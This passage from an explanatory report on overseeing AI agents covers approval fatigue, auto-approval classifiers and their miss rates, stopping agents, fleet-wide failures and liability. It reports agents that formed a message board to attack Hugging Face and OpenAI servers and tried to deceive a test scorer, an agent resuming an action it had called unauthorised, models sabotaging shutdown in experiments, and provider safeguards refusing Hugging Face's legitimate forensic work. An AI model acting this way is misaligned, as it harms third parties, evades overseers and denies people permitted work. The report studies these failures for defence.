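Having a person approve every call can use up most of the time an agent saves. In the customer-record merge, the agent was supposed to save half an hour, but spending 30 seconds on each of its fifty calls would take 25 minutes. Spending three seconds on each would take only two and a half minutes, but that is barely long enough to read a command.

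### How people supervise agents now

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls sampled from other companies' software that uses Anthropic's models. Claude rated each call. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer.

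These figures cover only one provider. Claude judged each call separately, so the figures miss calls that are dangerous only in combination. When Anthropic checked the ratings by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The 73% is therefore an upper limit on the involvement Anthropic could see, although customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. People were involved in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks and 87% on the simplest.

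Anthropic could follow whole sessions only in its own coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is the agent's work between a user's message and its next stop.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise differently, by letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, noting that in more than 90% of turns, even experienced users don't intervene.

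The interruption rate doesn't show which reading is right. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the five most common reasons was specifically to prevent harm. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Both readings could be true, since a user can watch the work closely and still examine far fewer individual actions. A company needs to know what share of harmful actions each group stopped, but the study did not measure this.

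### Eighty decisions a day

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day, and a person has to approve only the irreversible ones. If 0.8% of the calls are irreversible, that is 80 decisions a day. Checking a payment against the invoice and the contract might take five minutes, so 80 such checks would take 6 hours and 40 minutes. At one minute each, they would take 80 minutes, but the reviewer would have to trust most of what the agent reported.

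The number also depends on the agent's job. Nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample came from software development, where many changes are easy to reverse. An agent that answers customers' emails takes an irreversible action every time it sends a reply.

The company also has to identify the irreversible actions correctly. If its classification misses 1 in 20, four irreversible actions a day run without approval. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,920 calls, the reviewer gets 99 unnecessary requests on top of the 76 real ones. A stricter classification would miss fewer irreversible actions but send the reviewer more requests.

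If 1 in 1,000 irreversible actions would do serious harm, 20 of the 20,000 that the agents would attempt over 250 working days would be harmful. The classification would let one of these through without review. Of the remaining 19, a reviewer who recognises 90% would stop about 17, while one who recognises 14%, close to what people achieved in an experiment, would stop about three. In this example, the reviewer's attention matters far more than the missed classification.

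### Habituation to prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they are willing to refuse when a request gives them something substantial to judge.

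Anthropic tested attention to permission prompts by having a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

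The testers may have been less careful than someone working on their own company's database, because they worked in an environment set up for the study and had less to lose. This is less likely to explain the decline within sessions, because the environment was artificial throughout. The decline also fits Yan's finding, described earlier, that users had approved most of the agent actions that went beyond their requests.

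Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had used the mode that bypasses permissions or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour inside OpenAI. A sizable minority of users there had allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data.

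A company that still wants people to decide could ask them fewer, broader questions. The gap between 39% and 3% suggests that people examine a plan more carefully than a command, although approving a sensible plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it at every step.

### Approval by a second model

Both Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a second model in place of the person. OpenAI's version, Auto-review, examines actions only when they would leave the agent's sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions:

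| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the second model | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

A person would otherwise have faced 720 requests. With three, there is time to study each one.

Anthropic's version, auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the second model, a classifier, receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so they can't influence the classifier, and removes the tools' results because hostile instructions usually arrive in them.

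The classifier works in two stages. A quick check blocks anything doubtful, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the quick check blocked. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process blocked 0.4%. Most wrongly blocked actions require only a retry, because the agent receives the reason for the block and can look for another way.

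The slower check also let more harmful actions through. On 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

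Other tests produced very different miss rates:

| System | Test | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real cases of exceeding instructions | 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode | The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Claude Code auto mode | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic's improvements | 7% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios | 81% |
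| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic cases of exceeding instructions | 9.7% |

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes the test that produced the 81% figure. Many of the risky changes in the test were file edits, which auto mode allows within a project without running the classifier. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so 81% is a poor estimate for ordinary work, though vague requests are also common in offices.

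The difference between these rates can determine whether an agent is profitable for a company. In the earlier example with ten systems, the expected harm was 100 dollars per task and the gain was 20 dollars. If a classifier misses 17% of harmful actions, and those are as costly as the ones it catches, the expected harm falls to 17 dollars and the company gains 3 dollars per task. But the 17% estimate comes from only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. At 30%, the company would lose 10 dollars per task.

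Having a person review the commands the classifier allows might not help much. In the tester study, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers refused only six of those. The classifier and testers together would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. A careful expert could do much better than the testers. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

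Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic sells the product it tested and reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, so independent tests deserve particular weight.

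Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands. Auto-review also can't protect against a model that hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

### Showing the approver what a command does

An approver who reads only a command may not be able to tell what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", which runs whatever cleaning instructions a project's files contain. The command removes temporary files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another.

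The Caper system runs each command in a sandbox before a second model decides whether to approve it. Caper copies the sandbox, runs the command with the network disconnected, and gives the second model a short report of which files changed, which passwords the command read and which connections it attempted. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise it restores the copy and tells the agent why.

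On 682 coding tasks where the obvious approach could do harm, the agent caused harm in 19.7% without approval, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so Anthropic's own version might have scored differently. The agent also completed fewer tasks safely under Caper (48.6%) than without approval (57.4%).

A second test paired 102 dangerous tasks with 102 harmless ones that used the same request and command and differed only in the code that the command ran. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and interfered with 1.0% of the harmless ones. Without the report of effects, the same approving model blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones. The report raised the cost from 1.7 to 1.9 cents per task.

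A list of the files about to be deleted would probably help a human approver too, but Wu and colleagues tested only models. Caper also can't test actions that take effect outside the sandbox. It could have shown that the PocketOS agent was trying to contact Railway, but not what the request would delete. The tests also didn't include an attacker who designs a program to behave well in the sandbox and do damage later.

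### When stopping helps

Watching and interrupting works only if harm unfolds more slowly than someone can respond:

time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect < time until the harm is done

The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, which left no realistic chance of stopping the agent. Half of all Claude Code turns finish within about 45 seconds, so a user who looks away briefly may come back to find the work complete. Stopping an agent is more useful when the harm accumulates. Suppose an agent is sending 600 invoices with the wrong amounts, and someone takes six minutes to notice and stop it. By then, 360 customers have received a wrong bill if the agent sends one invoice a second, but only six have if it sends one a minute, although the whole batch would then take ten hours. A company can therefore make stopping more effective by slowing down the actions it most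 wants to be able to stop.

Automatic monitoring can provide earlier warning. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. A typical Claude Code turn has around ten actions in 45 seconds, so 3.7 steps would take about 17 seconds. A program could stop the agent in that time, but a person would probably not have finished reading the alert.

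Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause damage. Perez compares agents with chemical plants, where a sudden shutdown can cause the chemical release it was meant to prevent, so operators have to close systems in a set order. If an agent is moving customer records to a new database and has deleted half of them from the old one, stopping leaves neither database complete. It may be safer to let the agent finish the current batch, or to roll the batch back if its transaction is still open.

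A stop may also halt only part of the system. Closing the agent's window doesn't cancel a queued email or a job the agent scheduled for midnight. Perez points out that withdrawing a password or cutting a connection stops the software that carries out the agent's requests, whatever the model produces.

Instructions to stop an agent are unreliable. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. They resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the developer's standing instructions than when it was in the user's message. The scenarios were artificial, and the rate was about 16% in a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations. Agents can also obey the wrong person. At the request of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's, one agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed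 over its administrative privileges.

Some agents stop automatically. Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is present during a scheduled run, the request waits until someone opens the session, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). This pause prevents further harm from the agent, but a job that stops at midnight may stay half-finished until morning.

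### The legal duty to stop

The EU's AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act classifies systems as high-risk based largely on what they are used for, and an agent that merges customer records would probably not qualify. The company supplying a high-risk system must build in this ability, and the company using the system must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk. Perez notes that the Act doesn't specify who may order a halt, what evidence they need or when the system may restart.

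Other countries have weaker rules on stopping AI systems. South Korean law provides for an emergency shutdown, but only at a government agency's request. No American law written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system, although a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in Congress in July 2026. Of the 40 laws, standards and company policies that Perez examined, seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to resume.

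Perez also had two language models classify reports from the AI Incident Database, and found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 incidents. That figure is weak evidence about agents alone, since the reports also cover deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores. In those cases someone could often have intervened but lacked clear authority, whereas with agents and physical machines, people mostly lacked the technical ability to stop them.

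Stopping an AI system can cause harm even when those who stop it have the authority and technical means to do so. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access did not return until 1 July. A business whose agents depended on those models would have needed another way to do the work.

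People may also fail to use a stop button that is available to them. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. An agent's mistakes are usually much harder to see than a trapped man, so a company can't assume that employees will use a stop button just because it exists. It has to name the people who may stop the agent, tell them which signs justify doing so, and list every password and scheduled job they need to cancel. By rehearsing the procedure on a test system, the company can also measure how long a stop takes and compare that with how quickly the agent could do harm.

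## When many agents fail together

A company may test one agent and then run a thousand copies of it. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of failing each day. If the copies fail independently, an average of ten will fail per day, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. The chance of more than 20 failures in a day is below 1 in 500, so a company with enough staff to repair 20 a day will rarely fall behind.

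In a common failure, many agents fail at the same time because they share a fault, such as a bad update to the model they all run on. Now suppose that every failure is of this kind. The average is still ten failures a day, but all 1,000 agents fail on one day out of 100 and none fail on the other 99. The same staff would need 50 days to repair the damage.

| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
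|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular agent fails | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of failures | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | About 3 | About 100 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | Practically zero | 1% |

Testing a single agent can't distinguish the two cases, because its failure rate is the same in both. Running many copies helps less than it seems to. A thousand copies that each do one task a day would complete 300,000 tasks in 300 days. If none failed, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 1 in 100,000. But if a shared fault affects every copy on the same day, the company has only 300 independent trials, and the upper limit is 1 in 100.

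### The loss that remains in a large fleet

Insurers and banks reduce risk by pooling many separate losses. The second chapter of Nagaraj and Lee's work examines how far this works for a fleet, meaning many agents in use at the same time. In their model, each agent has ordinary losses that are independent of the others' and average μ. With probability p, a common shock also costs every agent an extra amount M. The average loss per agent is

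μ + M × p

As the fleet grows, the expected shortfall per agent approaches

μ + M × p / (1 − τ)

where τ is the level at which the company measures the shortfall, and shocks are no more frequent than 1 − τ.

Suppose ordinary losses average $150 per agent each month, and in 3% of months a shock adds $1,000 to each agent's losses. The average monthly loss is then $180 per agent. The expected shortfall at the 95% level is the average loss in the company's worst 5% of months. Shocks occur in three-fifths of those months, so the shortfall is 150 + 1,000 × 0.6, or $750 per agent. Growing the fleet from 1,000 agents to 2,000 evens out the ordinary losses a little more, but the total shortfall still doubles, from about $750,000 to $1.5 million. Without the shock, the shortfall per agent would fall towards $150 as the fleet grew.

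A similar floor applies to irreversible harm. Suppose an irreversible event costs $100,000, and each agent has a 1% chance of causing one in a normal month and a 50% chance during a shock. If shocks occur in 3% of months, the expected shortfall for a large fleet is $30,400 per agent. If a shock could reach only half of the agents, the expected shortfall would fall to $15,700. Staged updates limit how many agents a shock can reach. If a company gives a faulty new model to 50 of its 1,000 agents first, it will lose the work of only those 50, provided the fault appears before the other 950 get the update.

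Nagaraj and Lee again assume that review comes too late to prevent irreversible harm. Even if a person had to approve irreversible actions beforehand, a shock that made 1,000 agents request approval at once would leave very little time for each decision.

### The threshold for spread

A fault can also start in one agent and spread to others, for example through shared passwords or files. If each agent is connected to c others on average, and a fault has probability q of passing along any one connection, then each faulty agent passes the fault to roughly β = cq other agents, where β is called the branching ratio.

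If β is below 1, the fault dies out after reaching a few agents. If β is above 1, the fault may reach a large share S of the fleet, given by

S = 1 − e^(−βS)

Suppose each agent is connected to eight others. If the fault has a 10% chance of passing along each connection, β is 0.8 and the fault reaches about five agents on average, including the first. At 15%, β is 1.2 and a large outbreak reaches about 31% of the fleet. When β is 2, a large outbreak reaches 80%.

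Even above the threshold, some faults die out before they become large outbreaks. When β is 1.2, about 69% of faults that start in a single agent die out. The chance that the first three all die out is one in three, and seeing this happen could persuade a company that its fleet is safe.

A fault can also spread through the messages that agents send one another. A compromised agent can ask another to do something harmful, and the second agent may comply using its own legitimate permissions. This resembles prompt injection, except that the hostile text comes from another agent in the fleet. Nagaraj and Lee add the branching ratios for the two routes, so a fleet with a ratio of 0.8 through shared systems and 0.4 through messages has a total of 1.2. A company that checked only the shared systems would wrongly conclude that the fleet was below the threshold.

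Adding the two ratios assumes that an agent persuaded by a message can then spread the fault by both routes. If it can only pass the message on, the larger ratio has to exceed 1, and this fleet would stay below the threshold.

### Dividing the fleet and mixing models

A company can limit how far a fault spreads by dividing its agents into groups that share no passwords, tools or files. With a branching ratio of 2, an outbreak that reaches 80% of an undivided fleet would reach only 5% of a fleet divided into 16 groups. But an attacker who starts an outbreak in every group still reaches 80% of the fleet. Messages between the groups can also spread the fault, and a bad update to a model that all the groups use affects them all at once.

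Using several models reduces the number of agents exposed to any one bad update. It also makes an attack less likely to spread, because an attack designed for one model may fail against another. It does not help with a fault in a tool that all the models use. A misleading message may also work on several models, since it exploits the task more than the software, though Nagaraj and Lee treat this as an open question.

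Their most surprising result is that agents can share a risk even when they have no model or tool in common. Suppose each agent partly follows the others' behaviour, and so adds a fraction λ of their average loss to its own. The average loss then rises from μ to μ / (1 − λ). If μ is 150 dollars, the average loss is 167 dollars when λ is 0.1 and 375 dollars when λ is 0.6. If λ is usually 0.1 but rises to 0.6 in the 3% of months when conditions are bad, the average loss is 173 dollars, but the expected shortfall at the 95% level is 292 dollars.

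Whether agents behave like this is uncertain. Nagaraj and Lee report a 2025 experiment in which Hansen and Lee repeated a study of herding among financial professionals, using language models instead of people. The models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the people. Cascades, in which participants ignore their own information and follow the crowd, made up 0–9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the people's. Models instructed to maximise profit began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable, but passed up most of those opportunities. These results are reassuring about ordinary conditions, but the fleet result depends on agents following one another more under stress, and nobody has tested whether they do.

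Like the single-agent formula, the fleet model is not calibrated to real data, so it is more useful for comparing designs than for forecasting losses. The most important number, the probability of a common shock, is also the hardest to estimate, because a company may have had only one fleet-wide failure or none. It is impossible to tell from total losses alone whether agents shared a fault, passed it on or followed one another.

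### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve hidden text as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. It switched off some of the safeguards on its public models so that the test would measure their full ability.

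On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the same place as an improvised message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

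About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July. In a separate analysis of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, METR found that over 90% quickly joined in, though some may have done so only briefly.

The agents also divided up the work. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would give the others useful information. METR concluded that the group reached results that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

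Messages from other agents could also override an agent's caution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused after noting in its written reasoning that an action against Hugging Face was unauthorised. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. Other agents refused to take part, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

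METR found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the hidden text without solving their tasks, but they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they looked for information that would help them deceive it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the attack did not improve the agents' scores. OpenAI puts more weight on attempts to look up solutions online, but it also describes agents that continued the attack for days after they had the correct text.

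The intrusion did real harm, though less than the agents' access might have allowed. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator-level access to a connected group of machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with the public models or datasets that its users rely on. The company was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data. It had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace passwords and keys, hire outside investigators and analyse more than 17,000 recorded events.

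The agents also attacked OpenAI, gaining full administrator access to one of its research clusters between 13 and 19 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day, four days after Hugging Face had made that intrusion public.

### The missed warnings and the pauses

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. Agents in training had started leaving messages for one another in May, and an internal team noticed some of this late that month. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that it did not need to be stopped. Agent activity then caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed its security tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for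 that response did not know how significant the communication between agents was.

After discovering the attack, OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs and locked away the research model that had driven most of it. It later paused reinforcement learning for its newest models intended for release. When OpenAI published its account on 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and some other research was slowly resuming under stricter controls. For the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

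OpenAI believes its usual safeguards would have made a large difference. In its own tests after the attack, the instructions and controlling software used in ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had improved that monitoring using what it learned from the investigation, so that result is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a different kind of incident.

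Making agents 100 times less likely to start a message board can matter a great deal in a large fleet, because one agent is enough to start one. Suppose 1 agent in 10,000 would start a board. A company that ran 1,000 separate tests would have a 90% chance of never seeing this happen. If the company then launched 30,000 agents, there would be a 95% chance that at least one started a board. If the rate were 1 in a million, that chance would be 3%.

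### How far the case generalises

The attack shows that copies of one developer's agents can coordinate without permission and cause harm that nobody directed. OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face agree that agents carried it out. OpenAI and METR also agree on the main facts about how the agents behaved, although METR depended on OpenAI for its data.

The exact counts are less certain. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had too much material to read by hand, so it relied heavily on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 agent records also contained actions that the agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments.

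The conditions were unusual because the agents were told to attack software, ran without the normal safeguards and often had impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the required way. An agent that merges customer records has less reason to look for a way to cheat, although it may also get an impossible task, such as matching records that lack the necessary information.

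The case gives almost no information about how often such events happen in ordinary use. The tens of thousands of agents shared the same infrastructure, and many could read the same messages, so it is better to count the attack as one event than as tens of thousands of independent trials. The underlying behaviour seems to be more common. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May, and METR notes similar boards in incidents involving other companies' agents, but neither observation gives a rate of serious harm.

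### Errors that different models share

METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to the internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. Having a second model didn't prevent the spread, but OpenAI developed both models. The percentages don't show which model's agents were more likely to join, because that depends on how many agents OpenAI launched with each model.

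The shared fault was partly in the tasks. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Many of them were probably impossible, so switching to another model would not have removed the problem that led agents to look for help.

Models from different companies can fail in the same way too. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model on its own machines. If a company keeps a second commercial provider as a backup, both could refuse the same urgent work.

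Hansen and Lee's experiment points to another possible source of shared errors. They reversed the usual colours of a signal, so that red meant good news and green meant bad, and stated the probabilities in full. About a quarter of the models' decisions then became outright errors, such as buying on bad news. The researchers think the models had absorbed a human colour convention from their training. Other models trained on similar text could have the same weakness, but the experiment doesn't measure how often different models make the same mistake on the same decision. Gray Swan's finding that attackers could hijack all 13 models in its competition doesn't measure this either, since different attacks may have worked on each.

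Shared errors matter most when one model checks another. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records of the attack and found that the model often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The first reviewing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

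Suppose an agent attempts a harmful action in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and a reviewing model misses 10% of harmful actions in a general test. If the two models' errors are independent, 1 task in 10,000 ends in harm. If the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the agent and misses 60% of its harmful actions, the rate is six times as high. A company can check for this by testing the reviewer on mistakes its own agent has made, including some that the agent justified in its written reasoning.

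## Who bears the loss, and when to deploy

A company that uses an agent keeps the gain from the agent's work but may pay for only part of the harm. This can happen even if the law makes the company liable for all the harm, because a company can't pay more than it has.

### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a person or company "judgment proof" if it can't pay the full damages a court awards. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that being judgment proof weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000. The expected penalty is then smaller than the expected harm, so they engage in too many risky activities and take too few precautions.

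Suppose a firm worth $1 million wants to use an agent that would gain it $250,000 a year. The agent can reach customers' systems, and each year there is a 1% chance of a serious failure that would cost those customers $50 million. The expected harm is therefore $500,000 a year. But the firm can lose at most $1 million, so its own expected loss is only $10,000. On average, the firm comes out $240,000 ahead each year, while the firm and its customers together are $250,000 worse off. The agent produces an expected net gain for the firm and its customers together only if the annual chance of failure is below 0.5%, but the firm itself expects to gain at any chance below 25%.

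The firm also has too little reason to make the agent safer. If tighter permissions cost $50,000 a year and cut the chance of failure to 0.2%, they would reduce the expected harm by $400,000. The firm's own expected cost would fall by only $8,000, so a firm that considers only its own money won't pay for them.

The incentive also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell found that negligence gives a firm with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful, because a careful firm escapes liability completely. Suppose the firm were worth $6 million and a court would accept the tighter permissions as sufficient care. Spending $50,000 on them would save the firm $60,000 in expected liability under negligence but only $48,000 under strict liability, so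 it would adopt them only under negligence. But customers would then get nothing if the agent failed anyway.

Large companies may face the same problem. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* cites insurers' estimates that the biggest AI companies are accumulating potential liabilities of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers specialise in AI risks, so they have a commercial reason to stress the danger.

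### Insurance and asset requirements

A firm with few assets has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If the firm in the example bought full cover, 98% of its premium would pay for losses that it could otherwise leave to its customers. A government could instead make insurance compulsory, or allow only firms with enough assets to use such agents. The firm would then face these yearly costs, where each figure includes the tighter permissions, if the firm has them, and either its expected liability or a premium equal to the expected harm:

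| Arrangement | Cost without tighter permissions | Cost with them | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $10,000 | $52,000 | Uses the agent without them |
| Compulsory insurance, and the insurer can check permissions | $500,000 | $150,000 | Uses the agent with them |
| Compulsory insurance, but the insurer can't check permissions | $500,000 | $550,000 | Does not use the agent |
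| Minimum assets of $50 million | Not allowed | Not allowed | Does not use the agent |

Compulsory insurance works well if the insurer can check what the firm does, because tighter permissions then cut the premium from $500,000 to $100,000. Otherwise the insurer has to assume the firm is careless and charge $500,000, so the firm gives up the agent, even though careful use would have left a surplus of $100,000 a year. Shavell notes that insurers can verify safety devices more easily than staff training. For agents, an insurer could probably check permissions and backups, but would find it harder to tell whether employees read approval requests before accepting them.

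Even partial cover changes the incentive. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the person's expected liability is $1,000, whereas the premium alone for compulsory cover of $500,000 is $5,000. But when insurers can't observe how careful people are, compulsory insurance may be worse than a minimum asset requirement, because insured people have less to lose from an accident.

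An asset requirement has a different fault. It excludes small firms that could pay for the expected harm but not for an actual disaster. The firm in the example could easily pay a $100,000 premium, but it will never have $50 million.

### Liability in Europe

Another remedy is to let victims claim from other companies with more money. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, does this to some extent. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026 and treats software as a product. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), this includes software supplied as a cloud service. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

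The Directive mainly affects companies that make or supply agents. A company that only uses another firm's agent would not normally be liable under it, but one that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer.

Few of the losses described so far would qualify. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. The Directive excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. Someone who loses family photographs because of a defective agent could claim, but a company in PocketOS's position could not, nor could the car rental firms that lost their bookings.

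The Directive also doesn't cover money that an agent sends to the wrong account. *Agents IA* (2026), from the French AI news site ActuIA, reports that JPMorgan leaves losses from an AI agent with the customer. The Directive forbids contract terms that limit the liability it creates, but it creates none for a purely financial loss. The customer would have to rely on other national law, such as contract law, where the agreement's terms may matter a great deal.

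When a claim qualifies, the victim may be able to recover the full damages from a richer company. If a small firm builds a product around a defective model, the model's developer can be liable for all the damage as the maker of a component. But the developer escapes liability if it proves that the design of the finished product was at fault. A developer could use this defence if the small firm had given the agent a password that allowed more access than it needed. If nobody liable can pay, governments may compensate victims through special schemes, but the Directive doesn't require them to.

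A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers might argue this about a model's unexpected actions. The defence would be weak against a claim over prompt injection, because developers have publicly described that problem as unsolved. An attacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

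Each member state must write the European Union's rules into its own law by 9 December 2026, and progress is uneven. In October, Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) described Germany as well advanced and Spain as at an early stage. Ireland had published no draft law by 4 December, according to the law firm Matheson in *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

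Italy has gone further. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* explains that since 30 September 2026, people harmed by an AI system have been able to rely on a presumption that the system caused the harm, which the defendant can rebut. They can also sue the defendant's liability insurer directly, which helps when the defendant is bankrupt but had insurance that covers AI.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for a new law. The Parliament is divided on the question, as Stanciuc reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026). In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that software and AI systems should count as products, but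 it doesn't expect to publish its final report until late 2027.

### What insurers cover

Until recently, a company could often assume that its ordinary insurance policies covered harm caused by AI, because nothing in them excluded it. But in January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, the broadest of them removes injury, property damage and advertising claims from general liability cover.

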